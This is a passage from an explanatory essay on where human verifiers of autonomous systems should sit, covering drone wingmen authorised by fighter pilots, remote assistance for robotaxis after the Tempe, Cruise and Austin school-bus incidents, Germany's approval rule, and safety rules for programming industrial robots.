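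About 652 right shots and 14 wrong ones go ahead when the operator is on the ground, compared with about 884 and 19 when the operator is in the fighter, an increase of about 233 right shots and five wrong ones. If losing a right shot does a tenth as much harm as a wrong shot, and a wrong shot does as much harm as losing the pilot, putting the operator in the fighter is worthwhile as long as it raises the risk of losing the pilot by no more than about 1.8% per shot. If flying the fighter distracts the pilot enough to cut the share of wrong shots stopped from 60% to 40%, that limit falls to about 0.9%.

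The answer reverses if the aircraft shot down by mistake are airliners. Five extra wrong shots, each killing 200 people, would do far more harm than the 233 useful shots prevent under these assumptions, even if the pilot were in no danger.

Only the risk added by having the pilot authorise the drones' shots counts. If the fighter would be there anyway, making its pilot the operator adds little danger beyond the extra radio signals and the distraction. If the drones could do the mission alone and the pilot goes only to authorise their shots, the whole risk of the flight counts. The Air Force describes the drones as an addition to crewed fighters, not a replacement, so for now it may be more common that the fighter would be there anyway.

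### What the pilot can see from there

Being nearby probably helps a fighter pilot check a target less than it would help the soldier beside the white van. Some versions of the AIM-120 can hit aircraft more than 100 kilometres away. At that distance the pilot would see a symbol on a display, as the Patriot crews did.

The fighter's own sensors might correct the drone's mistake if they detect the same target. But using radar can give away a stealth fighter's position, so the pilot may prefer to leave the radar off and rely on the drone's. Δ*d* in the break-even formula is then about zero, and could be negative if the pilot is distracted.

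Pilots also have to learn when the software tends to be wrong. ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril* (2026) describes a flight in which the drone switched from a package called Hivemind to Anduril's own Lattice and repeated the same test points. A pilot who has learned one package's mistakes may not recognize the other's. But two drones running different packages might provide a better check, because the pilot could recheck any target on which the drones disagreed.

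### How many drones one person can supervise

In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control of simulated drones with automation that waited for the operator's consent and automation that acted unless the operator objected. Twelve participants supervised one, two or four drones during a search for targets. Some had a decision aid that was always right and others had one that was right 95% of the time, and none were told which. Automation that waited for consent had clear performance advantages over both alternatives. This supports having a pilot authorise a drone's actions, though the sample was small.

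*Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) reports a simulator experiment in which 42 US Navy personnel redirected missiles already in flight while doing other tasks. Each person handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse with 16. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance declines markedly once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time.

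None of the participants in either study was flying an aircraft. The 70% threshold shows roughly why that matters. Suppose each drone takes up 10% of a person's time. Someone with no other job could supervise seven before reaching the threshold. A pilot who already spends 50% of the time flying could supervise two, which is also the number in the Air Force's early plan. In a fight, flying alone might take 70% or more, leaving no time for the drones when they are most likely to propose a shot.

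The controls can make this better or worse. In the October 2025 flight, the F-22 pilot commanded the MQ-20 from a tablet. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that a General Atomics vice president admitted it is really hard to manage a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons. The February 2026 test replaced the tablet with software running on the F-22 and a new pilot interface. SlashGear calls this more seamless but reports no workload measurements.

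Pilots also have to watch where the drones are. TWZ's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don’t Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge*, which cites US Marines, reports that avoiding collisions with crewed aircraft remains a problem. The drone itself poses this danger, and the risk increases as it flies closer.

### Three places for the authorising person

| Place | Exposure | Link to the drone | Attention |
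|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter nearby | High, from enemy missiles and possible collisions | Shortest and hardest to jam | Shared with flying and fighting |
| Larger aircraft 200 km back | Usually lower per person, but one missile could kill a whole crew | Line of sight, with a weaker signal unless the equipment is better | Someone on board can do nothing else |
| Ground station | Lowest if it is far from the fighting | Needs a relay or satellite beyond a few hundred kilometres | Undivided, with room for a colleague to give a second opinion |

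The larger aircraft looks like the best compromise if it has to be in the air anyway, for example to refuel fighters or watch the airspace with its radar, because adding an operator to its crew exposes only one more person. The crew of a radar aircraft may also know which friendly flights are due home, information that the Patriot crew lacked when it fired at the Tornado. Sending a large aircraft only to authorise shots would be much harder to justify, because it would put everyone on board at risk.

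A ground station isn't always safe either. Centrum.cz's *Anduril a F-22 Raptor* reports that in August 2026 the Air Force tested portable stations meant for scattered bases. Moving a station forward shortens its link to the drone but brings its crew within range of more missiles.

The job can also be split between an operator in the rear, who identifies the targets, and the fighter pilot, who directs the drones' movements and calls off a shot if something looks wrong. Either should be able to stop an attack without first persuading the other. At Uruzgan, the screeners had doubts about the target but could only pass them along.

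### Open questions about autonomy

The Congressional Research Service says future drones may respond faster and more effectively than human operators, and suggests that Congress weigh the risks and benefits of relying more on autonomy. The House Armed Services Committee has asked for a briefing on the interfaces pilots will use. A later Congressional Research Service report, *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026), is mainly about the size, cost and readiness of the crewed fighter force. Its short section on uncrewed aircraft discusses how the drones affect the number of fighters required and whether to count them towards that number, but not how much they should decide for themselves.

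Software reacts faster than a pilot, which is a good reason to let it dodge missiles but a weaker reason to let it choose whom to shoot, because the pilot, like the operator of a drone interceptor, can often approve the target earlier. The exception is a drone under attack that could save itself or the fighter only by shooting immediately. The Air Force would have to decide whether its promise of a human decision still applies in that case.

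Public accounts of the test flights don't include the figures needed to judge any of this, such as how often pilots stop a drone's wrong shot or needlessly refuse a right one. The Air Force could collect these figures without firing a missile, using the Joint Simulation Environment, a highly realistic virtual range it already has for training and testing. Researchers there could plant friendly aircraft and airliners among the drones' proposed targets.

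In spring 2026, a pilot sitting in an F-35 parked at Edwards Air Force Base in California commanded an MQ-20 drone on a three-and-a-half-hour mission, according to Trimble in *Debrief*. *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the link worked beyond line of sight in what appears to be the same test. A simulator study could build on this by having pilots judge the same proposals from a drone in a parked cockpit and then while flying a fighter. The difference in their mistakes would show how much flying distracts them. Repeating the comparison with two drones, and then four, would show how quickly their judgement gets worse as drones are added.

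## Driverless cars: from the safety driver to the remote assistant

The person who checks a driverless car is in danger from traffic and from the car itself, rather than from deliberate attack. Companies usually begin with this person in the driver's seat. As they come to trust the software, they move them to the passenger seat, a following car or a distant office.

A safety driver monitors the car and intervenes when something looks wrong, but usually finds out what the car is going to do by watching it start. A remote assistant who is asked to approve a manoeuvre learns of it beforehand, and the car waits for the answer, so only approval is verification in the full sense.

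| Position | What the person can do | Danger from traffic | Approval in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | Steer and brake at once | Same as the car's | Rarely, because the car doesn't announce its plans in time |
| Passenger seat | Watch, take notes and sometimes stop the car | Same as the car's | Rarely |
| Following car | See the car from outside and reach it quickly | That of driving a second car | Only with a link to the first car |
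| Distant office | Answer the car's questions or propose a path | None | Yes, if the car stops and waits |

Riding in a test car is much safer than the military jobs. US roads had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, including pedestrians. At that rate, a safety driver who covers 30,000 miles a year has at most about a 0.04% chance of being killed each year, less than half the upper limit that Britain's safety regulator suggests for workers. Moving safety drivers to an office therefore saves few of their lives. The main saving is in wages, because a person in the seat can look after only one car.

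### The Uber crash in Tempe, 18 March 2018

In Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental software killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. The operator in the driver's seat had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a clear line of sight. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed the seconds before it in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

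| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and "other" | Still looking down until about 1 second before impact |
| 1.2 | Software recognizes an emergency but holds back its response for one second | Still looking down |
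| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Turns the steering wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The one-second pause was meant to prevent needless emergency braking and give the operator time to take over. But the alert came only after the pause, so an operator who relied on it would have had a fifth of a second to react.

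The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond in time to prevent the crash. The operator in the car had a television show streaming on her phone for the whole trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds straight. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and the NTSB considers such inattention a typical effect of reliable automation.

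Even drivers who know they may have to take over can be slow to do so. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The participants took between about 2 and 26 seconds.

The operator was in the car and shared the risk of a crash, but hitting a pedestrian is far more dangerous for the pedestrian than for someone in a large car, and the operator was unhurt. Her own safety therefore gave her little reason to watch for pedestrians. Most of the danger test drivers faced was also hard to prevent by watching the road ahead. In 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber's test cars had while driving themselves in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind.

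Uber had once put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. About five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to the driver's-seat operator, which let it run more cars. If two people each look away 34% of the time, independently, both look away at once only about 12% of the time. A colleague in the next seat would probably also have discouraged the operator from watching television. But the second person would also have been exposed to the dangers of traffic.

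Uber could have checked on its operators without putting anyone else at risk, because its cars already had inward-facing cameras. But supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. In ten months they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking because Volvo's radar could interfere with Uber's. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. An automatic brake like this does part of a monitor's job without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people.

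When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car, limited each person to four hours per shift in the driver's seat and tested at no more than 25 mph. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also kept Volvo's automatic braking on during tests.

The NTSB found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause of the crash and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had earlier decided not to charge Uber. An operator can therefore carry much of the legal risk even when the company has designed a job that people do badly.

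### How remote assistance works

Remote assistance means that a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice. It differs from remote driving, in which that person steers and brakes. After Sims, in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines*, wrote that Waymo's cars switched control to remote drivers, the article carried a correction: the staff supply information, and the software stays in control. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest US robotaxi service. A typical request goes like this:

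1. The car meets something that its software cannot interpret confidently, such as traffic cones that may or may not close a lane. It slows down or stops, and sends a question with live camera views.
2. An assistant looks at the views and works out what is happening.
3. The assistant answers the question or proposes a path around the obstacle.
4. The software compares the answer with what its own sensors detect, then decides whether to follow it. While it drives, it can still brake for anything that appears.

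A remote assistant verifies a car's proposed action only if the car waits for the answer and doesn't proceed when the answer is no. If the car proceeds before the assistant answers, the assistant is giving advice or, at best, monitoring.

### Why the car should stop before it asks

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a car travels about four metres during a link delay of 0.3 seconds. It travels much farther while the operator responds. The table assumes that an operator takes 1.5 seconds to react to an obvious hazard and seven seconds to make sense of an unfamiliar scene.

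| What the delay includes | Total delay | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 10 km/h | Distance if stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link only | 0.3 s | 4 m | 1 m | 0 |
| Link and reaction | 1.8 s | 25 m | 5 m | 0 |
| Link and understanding the scene | 7.3 s | 101 m | 20 m | 0 |

Hard braking from 50 km/h adds about another 14 metres.

The seven-second figure comes from *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), a laboratory experiment in which 34 people watched animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then tried to reconstruct where the other cars were and how fast they were going. Their placement of the cars improved with clip length only up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. The participants imagined themselves as drivers, but they watched on a screen, as a remote assistant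 does. An assistant also has to deal with unusual scenes, and so may need more than seven seconds.

Short delays matter more if the remote person steers, because every correction arrives late. *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving?* (Neumeier et al., 2019) reports a simulator study in which 28 people drove worse with a delay of even about 300 milliseconds. Remote driving therefore needs a very fast link, while remote assistance can mostly work over an ordinary one, provided the car stops first.

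Stopping first also gives the remote assistant time to replay the video or ask a colleague. Stopping doesn't help if the assistant misreads the scene, and the scene may change between the assistant's answer and the car's first movement. If a child steps out in those few seconds, the car's own sensors have to detect the child.

Some places are too dangerous to stop in. A car that halts in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and a car at 105 km/h covers about 200 metres in seven seconds. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had entered work zones. The agency called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo said it had temporarily restricted freeway operations (Digital Journal, 2026, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US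 freeways after California ban*). If a car can neither handle a stretch of road alone nor stop there safely, a remote assistant is little help, and the company should keep the car off that road.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Remote staff at Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, saw an accident almost as it happened but were too late to stop the worst part of it. A car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked but hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and ran over her.

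In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) used two reports commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct what happened next. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and began moving again 0.05 seconds later. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop meant to lower the risk of another crash. It dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. It came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact only because a wheel slipped against her body and the software detected a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

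Cruise's remote staff, who worked for a contractor in Arizona, connected within five seconds of the impact, while the car was already pulling over. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) made public, cites a Cruise employee's notes of conversations with them. According to the notes, one had seen the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and heard the bumps, and another had seen the car pulling over. Neither remark shows that they realized she was under the moving car, although Koopman's inference that they seemed to know about the dragging almost at once is plausible. One of them declined to speak to the law firm and the other never replied. The investigation could not settle exactly what the team saw (Fortune, 2024).

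The remote staff might have prevented the dragging if the car had stayed still. A wide-angle camera on its left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. A five-second pause would have been too short, since the staff had to connect and then understand what they saw. A better rule would keep the car still after any collision until a person has located everyone involved and approved the move.

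Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for remote help after a collision, even though it may block traffic. Cruise had faced heavy criticism for stranded cars, which may explain why its designers wanted the car to pull over quickly. But the traffic delay is small compared with the harm that waiting could prevent. If one collision in 1,000 left someone trapped underneath, and the car waited one minute after each collision, cars would block a lane for about 17 hours in total for every person spared from being dragged.

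He also argues that Cruise took people out of its cars too early, because someone inside could have stopped the dragging and perhaps slowed down before the first impact. The Tempe crash casts doubt on the claim about slowing down, since the operator there was too distracted to do so. The claim about stopping the dragging is much more convincing, because a collision makes even an inattentive person look up. The operator in Tempe was braking 0.7 seconds after the impact. A person in the seat may therefore be more dependable once something has gone wrong than during the long quiet stretches before.

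The remote staff's knowledge also failed to reach the people who needed it, much as the screeners' doubts had at Uruzgan. Remote staff had described the accident as a "minor collision", and Cruise at first graded it accordingly. An engineer told colleagues about the dragging only at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the accident, after looking at data from the remote centre. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors had called the emergency services, though a bystander did within about two minutes.

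On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits, accusing it of not disclosing the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

The response to a later accident in Santa Monica, California, was closer to what Koopman recommends. A Waymo car hit a student and stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. The student reported minor injuries. The assistant had time to consider the scene, but this accident was also less severe than the earlier one.

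### A wrong answer about a school bus in Austin

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports, in preliminary findings, that a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, passed a stopped school bus on 12 January 2026 after a person gave it false information. Until then, the car had done almost everything right. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, and Texas law forbids drivers to pass a bus under those conditions.

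The Waymo car, which had no passengers, was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in another lane. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and a fourth driver went past. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a human driver behind it did the same. Nobody was hurt.

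This was a missed error, and delay cannot explain it, because the car had stopped and could have waited as long as the assistant needed. The NTSB has not said why the assistant answered wrongly. The camera view may have been poor, or the assistant may have inferred from four human drivers passing the bus that its signals were off. A false veto would have done almost no harm, since an empty car would have waited a little longer behind a bus.

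The software could have treated the answer as evidence instead of as a fact. Suppose it had estimated a 90% chance that the signals were active, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

(0.90 × 0.05) ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 32%

With children about to cross, a one-in-three chance is more than enough reason to keep waiting, or to ask a second assistant who doesn't know the first one's answer. If a lorry blocks the camera's view of the stop arms, neither the calculation nor the second assistant helps much, because everyone may make the same mistake.

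The wording of the request also matters. The assistant answered a question about the bus, and the software used that answer to decide whether to pass. If the request had been "May I pass this bus?", the assistant would have had to consider children as well as lights, and could have refused if unsure about either.

The remote check was only one of the weak points. Waymo had already recalled the software of 3,067 cars that December, after Austin's school district reported at least 19 illegal passes (The Star, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, 2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another pass on 25 March.

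### Germany's approval rule

Of the arrangements discussed here, German law comes closest to requiring full verification. The Act on Autonomous Driving came into force on 28 July 2021. It allows cars to run without a driver in approved areas, provided that a natural person acts as technical supervisor and can intervene in an emergency (Luther, *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving*, 2021).

The supervisor is not a driver in another building. Slides by the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), sum up the approach as "no driver" and "no remote driving". According to Rödl & Partner's *Innovationspapier autonomes Fahren*, which describes the draft law, the supervisor may release a manoeuvre, specify one or deactivate the car. The car plans and carries out all the steering and braking itself. (A separate ordinance has allowed remote driving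 on German roads since December 2025, for a trial period of five years.)

Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, and the only way past is across a solid white line. Under sections 1e and 1f of the amended Road Traffic Act, the procedure is as follows:

1. The car recognizes that it can continue only by breaking a traffic rule. It puts itself into a minimal-risk state, which means standing still in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on.
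2. It proposes one or more manoeuvres to the supervisor, such as crossing the line at low speed, and sends the data needed to judge the situation.
3. The supervisor assesses the proposal. They may release the manoeuvre only if the data are good enough to judge it and it would not endanger traffic.
4. The car carries out the manoeuvre.

The remote assistant answers a specific question about a stationary car and does not have to watch the whole journey. People are much better suited to this than to watching a car drive correctly for four hours.

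According to Simmons & Simmons' *New German draft law on autonomous driving*, the car must also review any manoeuvre the supervisor instructs and refuse it if it would endanger other road users. If the connection fails, the car must go into the minimal-risk state. It then stays put until the connection returns, which may hold up traffic behind it.

The mutual check is strongest when the supervisor suggests the manoeuvre, because the car can then check it against separate evidence from its own sensors. It is weaker when the car proposes the manoeuvre, because if its sensors have missed a cyclist, they will probably miss the cyclist again, leaving the supervisor as the only independent check.

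The rule wouldn't necessarily have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. The Cruise car did not detect a problem that it needed to refer to a person, and it was moving to reach a minimal-risk condition, which German law lets a car do without approval. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring a person's approval for any movement after a collision, except where staying put is clearly more dangerous.

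In Germany, cars must also store data when the technical supervisor intervenes, according to CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*. If regulators compared those records with later accidents and near misses, they could estimate how often supervisors release a manoeuvre they should have refused. Finding manoeuvres that supervisors wrongly refused would take an extra step, such as having another person review video of the refusals.

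The law does not fix how many cars one supervisor may handle. In February 2026, the digital industry association Bitkom called in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* for technical supervision to become practical at larger scale. A company with twenty cars can easily follow a rule that a person must assess each unusual manoeuvre, but a company with thousands can follow it only if it hires enough supervisors or its cars need assessments less often.

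### Staffing and rules in late 2026

Waymo told Senator Ed Markey early in 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any one time, around half in the United States and half in the Philippines, according to Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*. *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI*, from The News International, puts the fleet at 3,000 cars, or about 43 per assistant. The assistants respond to cars that request help. They cannot watch 43 cars at once, although the article says they "monitor" them.

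Whether 70 people are enough depends on how often the cars request help. If each of the 3,000 cars sends one request an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, the work occupies 25 assistants. If an unusual event makes every car send six requests an hour, it occupies 150. These rates are hypothetical, but a surge in requests did overwhelm Waymo's remote team during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, and cars stood still at junctions.

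Requests for remote help tend to arrive in bursts because a power cut, flood or software fault affects many cars at once. Hiring enough assistants for the busiest hour would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. It is usually better to design the software to handle junctions without working lights, and to park the cars somewhere safe if the queue of requests gets too long.

Tesla says all its remote operators work in the United States, in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. When it launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, each car had a human monitor in the passenger seat. The News International reports that Tesla has since reduced the number of monitors, though some cars still carry one or are followed by another vehicle. A following car can be a useful intermediate step because its crew can help soon after a breakdown. But it adds a second vehicle to traffic, and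 its crew may see little of the road ahead of the robotaxi.

Tesla argues that domestic staff know local road rules better and have better network connections. Markey called Waymo's use of workers abroad "completely unacceptable". Sims raises the delay over long distances as a safety concern, but a few tenths of a second hardly matter when the car has stopped. Waymo says that its overseas staff are trained in US road rules and that a US team handles accidents and dealings with the police. The assistant who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, so domestic staff make mistakes too. Error rates for each site would be better evidence than where the staff work.

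Like drone crews, remote assistants may need support after what they witness. The Cruise contractors saw and heard a woman being run over.

US authorities have mostly acted after something went wrong. California suspended Cruise's permits and banned Waymo from freeways, while federal regulators have overseen recalls. Such penalties give companies a strong reason to avoid accidents, but they do not establish when a car must wait for a person.

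Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on journeys where no one in the car is responsible for driving. This role is closer to monitoring than to approval, and much depends on the detailed regulations. In 2025 the government planned to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued guidelines that let fully autonomous taxis use remote safety staff instead of someone in the car if the city government agrees. There must be at least one remote staff member for every three cars. At that ratio, Waymo's 3,000 cars would need 1,000 people on duty instead of 70.

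A person monitoring three cars can respond faster than one monitoring 43, which helps if the job is to notice trouble. But watching three cars that rarely have problems is also tedious, and the Uber operator failed while monitoring only one. For cars that stop and request help, a regulator could limit how long a car may wait for an answer and how often the answers may be wrong, instead of limiting how many cars each person handles.

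The second limit matters more as services grow. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If one ride in 20 produced a question and one answer in 1,000 were wrong, remote assistants would give about 76 wrong answers in a month. Most would probably do no harm, but one might send a car past a school bus. A company can measure its actual error rate by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the questions, including rare scenes that an assistant might otherwise see once a year.

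## Industrial robots: checking a robot's program from inside the fence

A factory robot usually works behind a fence, but the person who checks its movements sometimes has to step inside, where the arm can hit them or pin them against a post. Engineers have more control over this danger than an army has over enemy fire, because they can slow the arm, limit its reach and make it stop when the operator lets go of a switch. Most factory robots use no AI and repeat a program that a person wrote. They are still a useful comparison because an international standard, ISO 10218, sets conditions for standing beside a powered machine to check what it will do.

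### Why programmers enter the cell

*Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, says that programmers usually lead a robot's arm through its task with a portable control box called a teach pendant. They may have to stand within the arm's reach while the power is on. *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), acknowledges that programmers cannot do all of this work from outside the fence.

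A simulation shows the arm, the tool and the part as designed. It may not show a fixture bolted down four millimetres too far to the left or a hose that catches on a clamp. A programmer inside the cell can crouch to see how much room the gripper has and whether it holds the part straight. A camera can show some of this too, and OSHA notes that factories increasingly use cameras where workers need a view from a distance.

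A programmer standing close to a robot may still have a poor view of it. OSHA describes an accident in which the arm struck a worker during programming, and lists poor visibility from where the worker stood as one possible cause. Programmers also confuse directions, because an arm that hangs from the ceiling may move right when they expect it to move left. According to OSHA, the most common problem is that people become so familiar with a robot that they stand in dangerous places.

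Once the robot runs automatically, the fence keeps people out, so a missed error usually breaks a gripper or ruins a part. Suppose that 5% of new programs contain a collision, that checking from inside the fence catches 20 percentage points more of these collisions than checking from outside, and that each collision costs £20,000. Checking from inside would save an average of £200 per program. A firm that valued a worker's life at £2 million and used only the break-even formula would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per check. At 1,000 checks a year, the programmer would have almost a 10% chance of dying each year, nearly a hundred times the limit that Britain's regulator suggests for workers. The employer's duty to reduce risk rules that out, so the danger inside the fence must be very small before anyone enters.

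### What protects the person inside

The first part of the standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the robot, and the second covers the finished installation. The new edition does not apply to robots made before it was published, so many factories will use older protections for years. The new edition provides for an automatic mode and two manual modes, one at reduced speed and one at high speed. According to ANSI, the US standards institute, staff should be able to lock the mode selector in each position, for example with a removable key.

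At reduced speed, the robot may move at no more than 250 millimetres per second, less than a fifth of walking pace. The US standard already recommended this limit in the 1980s, according to OSHA (1987). The low speed gives people time to step away and makes a blow less severe. DGUV considers bumping generally the only hazard at this speed, but wants the arm to move even more slowly where it could crush or shear a hand.

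Some older robots depend on ordinary software to keep the speed down. DGUV warns that such a robot could suddenly move faster, and that only a working enabling switch would then protect the programmer. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 makes reduced speed a mandatory safety function with a default level of reliability, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft, adds that speed must be safely monitored in this mode for robots in Class II, the more powerful of two new classes. IDEC, which makes safety switches, says that most industrial robots belong to Class II.

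The enabling switch has three positions. The robot can move only while the programmer holds the switch in the middle position, and it stops if they let go or squeeze harder. The third position exists because a frightened person may clench their hand instead of opening it. DGUV explains that pressing the switch must not start a movement by itself, so the programmer also has to hold down a second control. Because the programmer has to keep holding both throughout the movement, the robot stops if they faint or drop the pendant. This safeguard fails if someone tapes the switch down, and DGUV tells employers to warn their staff about this.

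Having sole control of the robot protects the person inside the fence from the actions of colleagues outside. A robot manual, *Safe Working Procedures*, tells programmers to take the pendant inside with them so that nobody else can take control of the robot without their knowledge. OSHA describes an accident in which a worker mistakenly switched on the power while a colleague was servicing a robot, and the arm struck the colleague's hand. If other people also have to be inside, DGUV calls for extra protection, such as an enabling switch for each of them.

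A signal from another machine is harder to control than a colleague at the gate. *Safety, Operation Panel, Teach Pendant*, another robot manual, states that external signals can change a robot's movements without warning. Some robots also have a connection that lets the manufacturer diagnose faults and send commands remotely. The person inside the fence therefore needs an enabling switch that no remote command can override.

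### How far the arm travels before it stops

DGUV divides a robot's stopping time into the time its control system takes to react and the time the arm takes to brake. A person who notices a wrong movement also needs time to release the switch. If the arm brakes steadily, the distance it travels is

distance = *v* × (*h* + *c* + *b* / 2)

where *v* is its speed, *h* the human reaction time, *c* the control system's reaction time and *b* the braking time. The table uses illustrative values: 0.1 seconds for the control system, and a braking time of 0.1 seconds from 250 mm per second and 0.5 seconds from 2,000 mm per second.

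| What triggers the stop | Human reaction time | Travel from 250 mm/s | Travel from 2,000 mm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety sensor | None | 4 cm | 70 cm |
| An alert operator | 0.5 s | 16 cm | 1.7 m |
| A surprised operator | 1 s | 29 cm | 2.7 m |

At reduced speed, an alert programmer who keeps half a metre away can stop the arm before it reaches them, but at full speed it would reach them before they had released the switch. The actual stopping distance depends on the load and on how far the arm is extended, so DGUV treats manufacturers' figures as standard values that installers must confirm on the actual machine.

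### Checking at full speed

A slow rehearsal can miss faults that appear only at working speed. The sideways acceleration on a part moving around a curve is its speed squared divided by the radius. With a radius of half a metre, this is 0.125 metres per second squared at the reduced speed of 250 mm per second and 8 at 2,000 mm per second, or 64 times as much. A suction gripper that holds a metal panel securely during the slow check may throw it across the cell once the robot speeds up. At full speed, hoses also swing more, and the arm may arrive before a conveyor or another robot is ready.

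A rehearsal at any speed can also miss part of the program. OSHA notes that some movements happen so rarely that they take people by surprise, and that one program can call another with a different speed or position. A programmer who watches ten normal cycles may never see what the robot does when a part is missing, but can find out by removing a part and watching from outside the fence.

DGUV's guide, which follows the previous edition of the standard, sets conditions for manual operation at high speed. The programmer must choose the mode separately, press an additional button and hold both the enabling switch and the movement control. The high-speed option expires if nobody uses the enabling switch for more than five minutes. The programmer also needs a protected position, with at least half a metre between the robot's range and the fence, because the 1.7 metres of travel shown in the table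 leaves little chance of reacting in time. Installers therefore have to restrict the arm's range, allowing for its braking distance.

It is usually better for the programmer to leave the cell before running the program at full speed. The programmer has already seen the clearances close up, and most of the remaining faults, such as a swinging hose or a dropped part, are visible through the fence or on a camera. Δ*d* in the break-even formula is therefore close to zero for the high-speed check. DGUV also says that troubleshooting should start from outside the danger area.

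Some processes need to be watched for longer than anyone can hold a switch. DGUV allows a special mode without the switch only in exceptional cases, and the customer must first convince the manufacturer that it is absolutely necessary. The manufacturer must then reduce the risk by technical means as far as possible, and must not provide the mode if too much risk remains. Other dangerous checks would benefit from the same order, because someone has to justify the operator's presence before discussing how to protect them.

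### Injuries and deaths

Fatal accidents with robots are rare. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the national census of fatal work injuries and found 41 deaths in 26 years. About 83% involved stationary robots, and in 78% a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. Maintenance includes work other than checking a program, such as replacing a worn cable, so the figures do not measure the risk of verification alone. Few if any of these deaths could have involved learned control, because factories hardly used it at the time.

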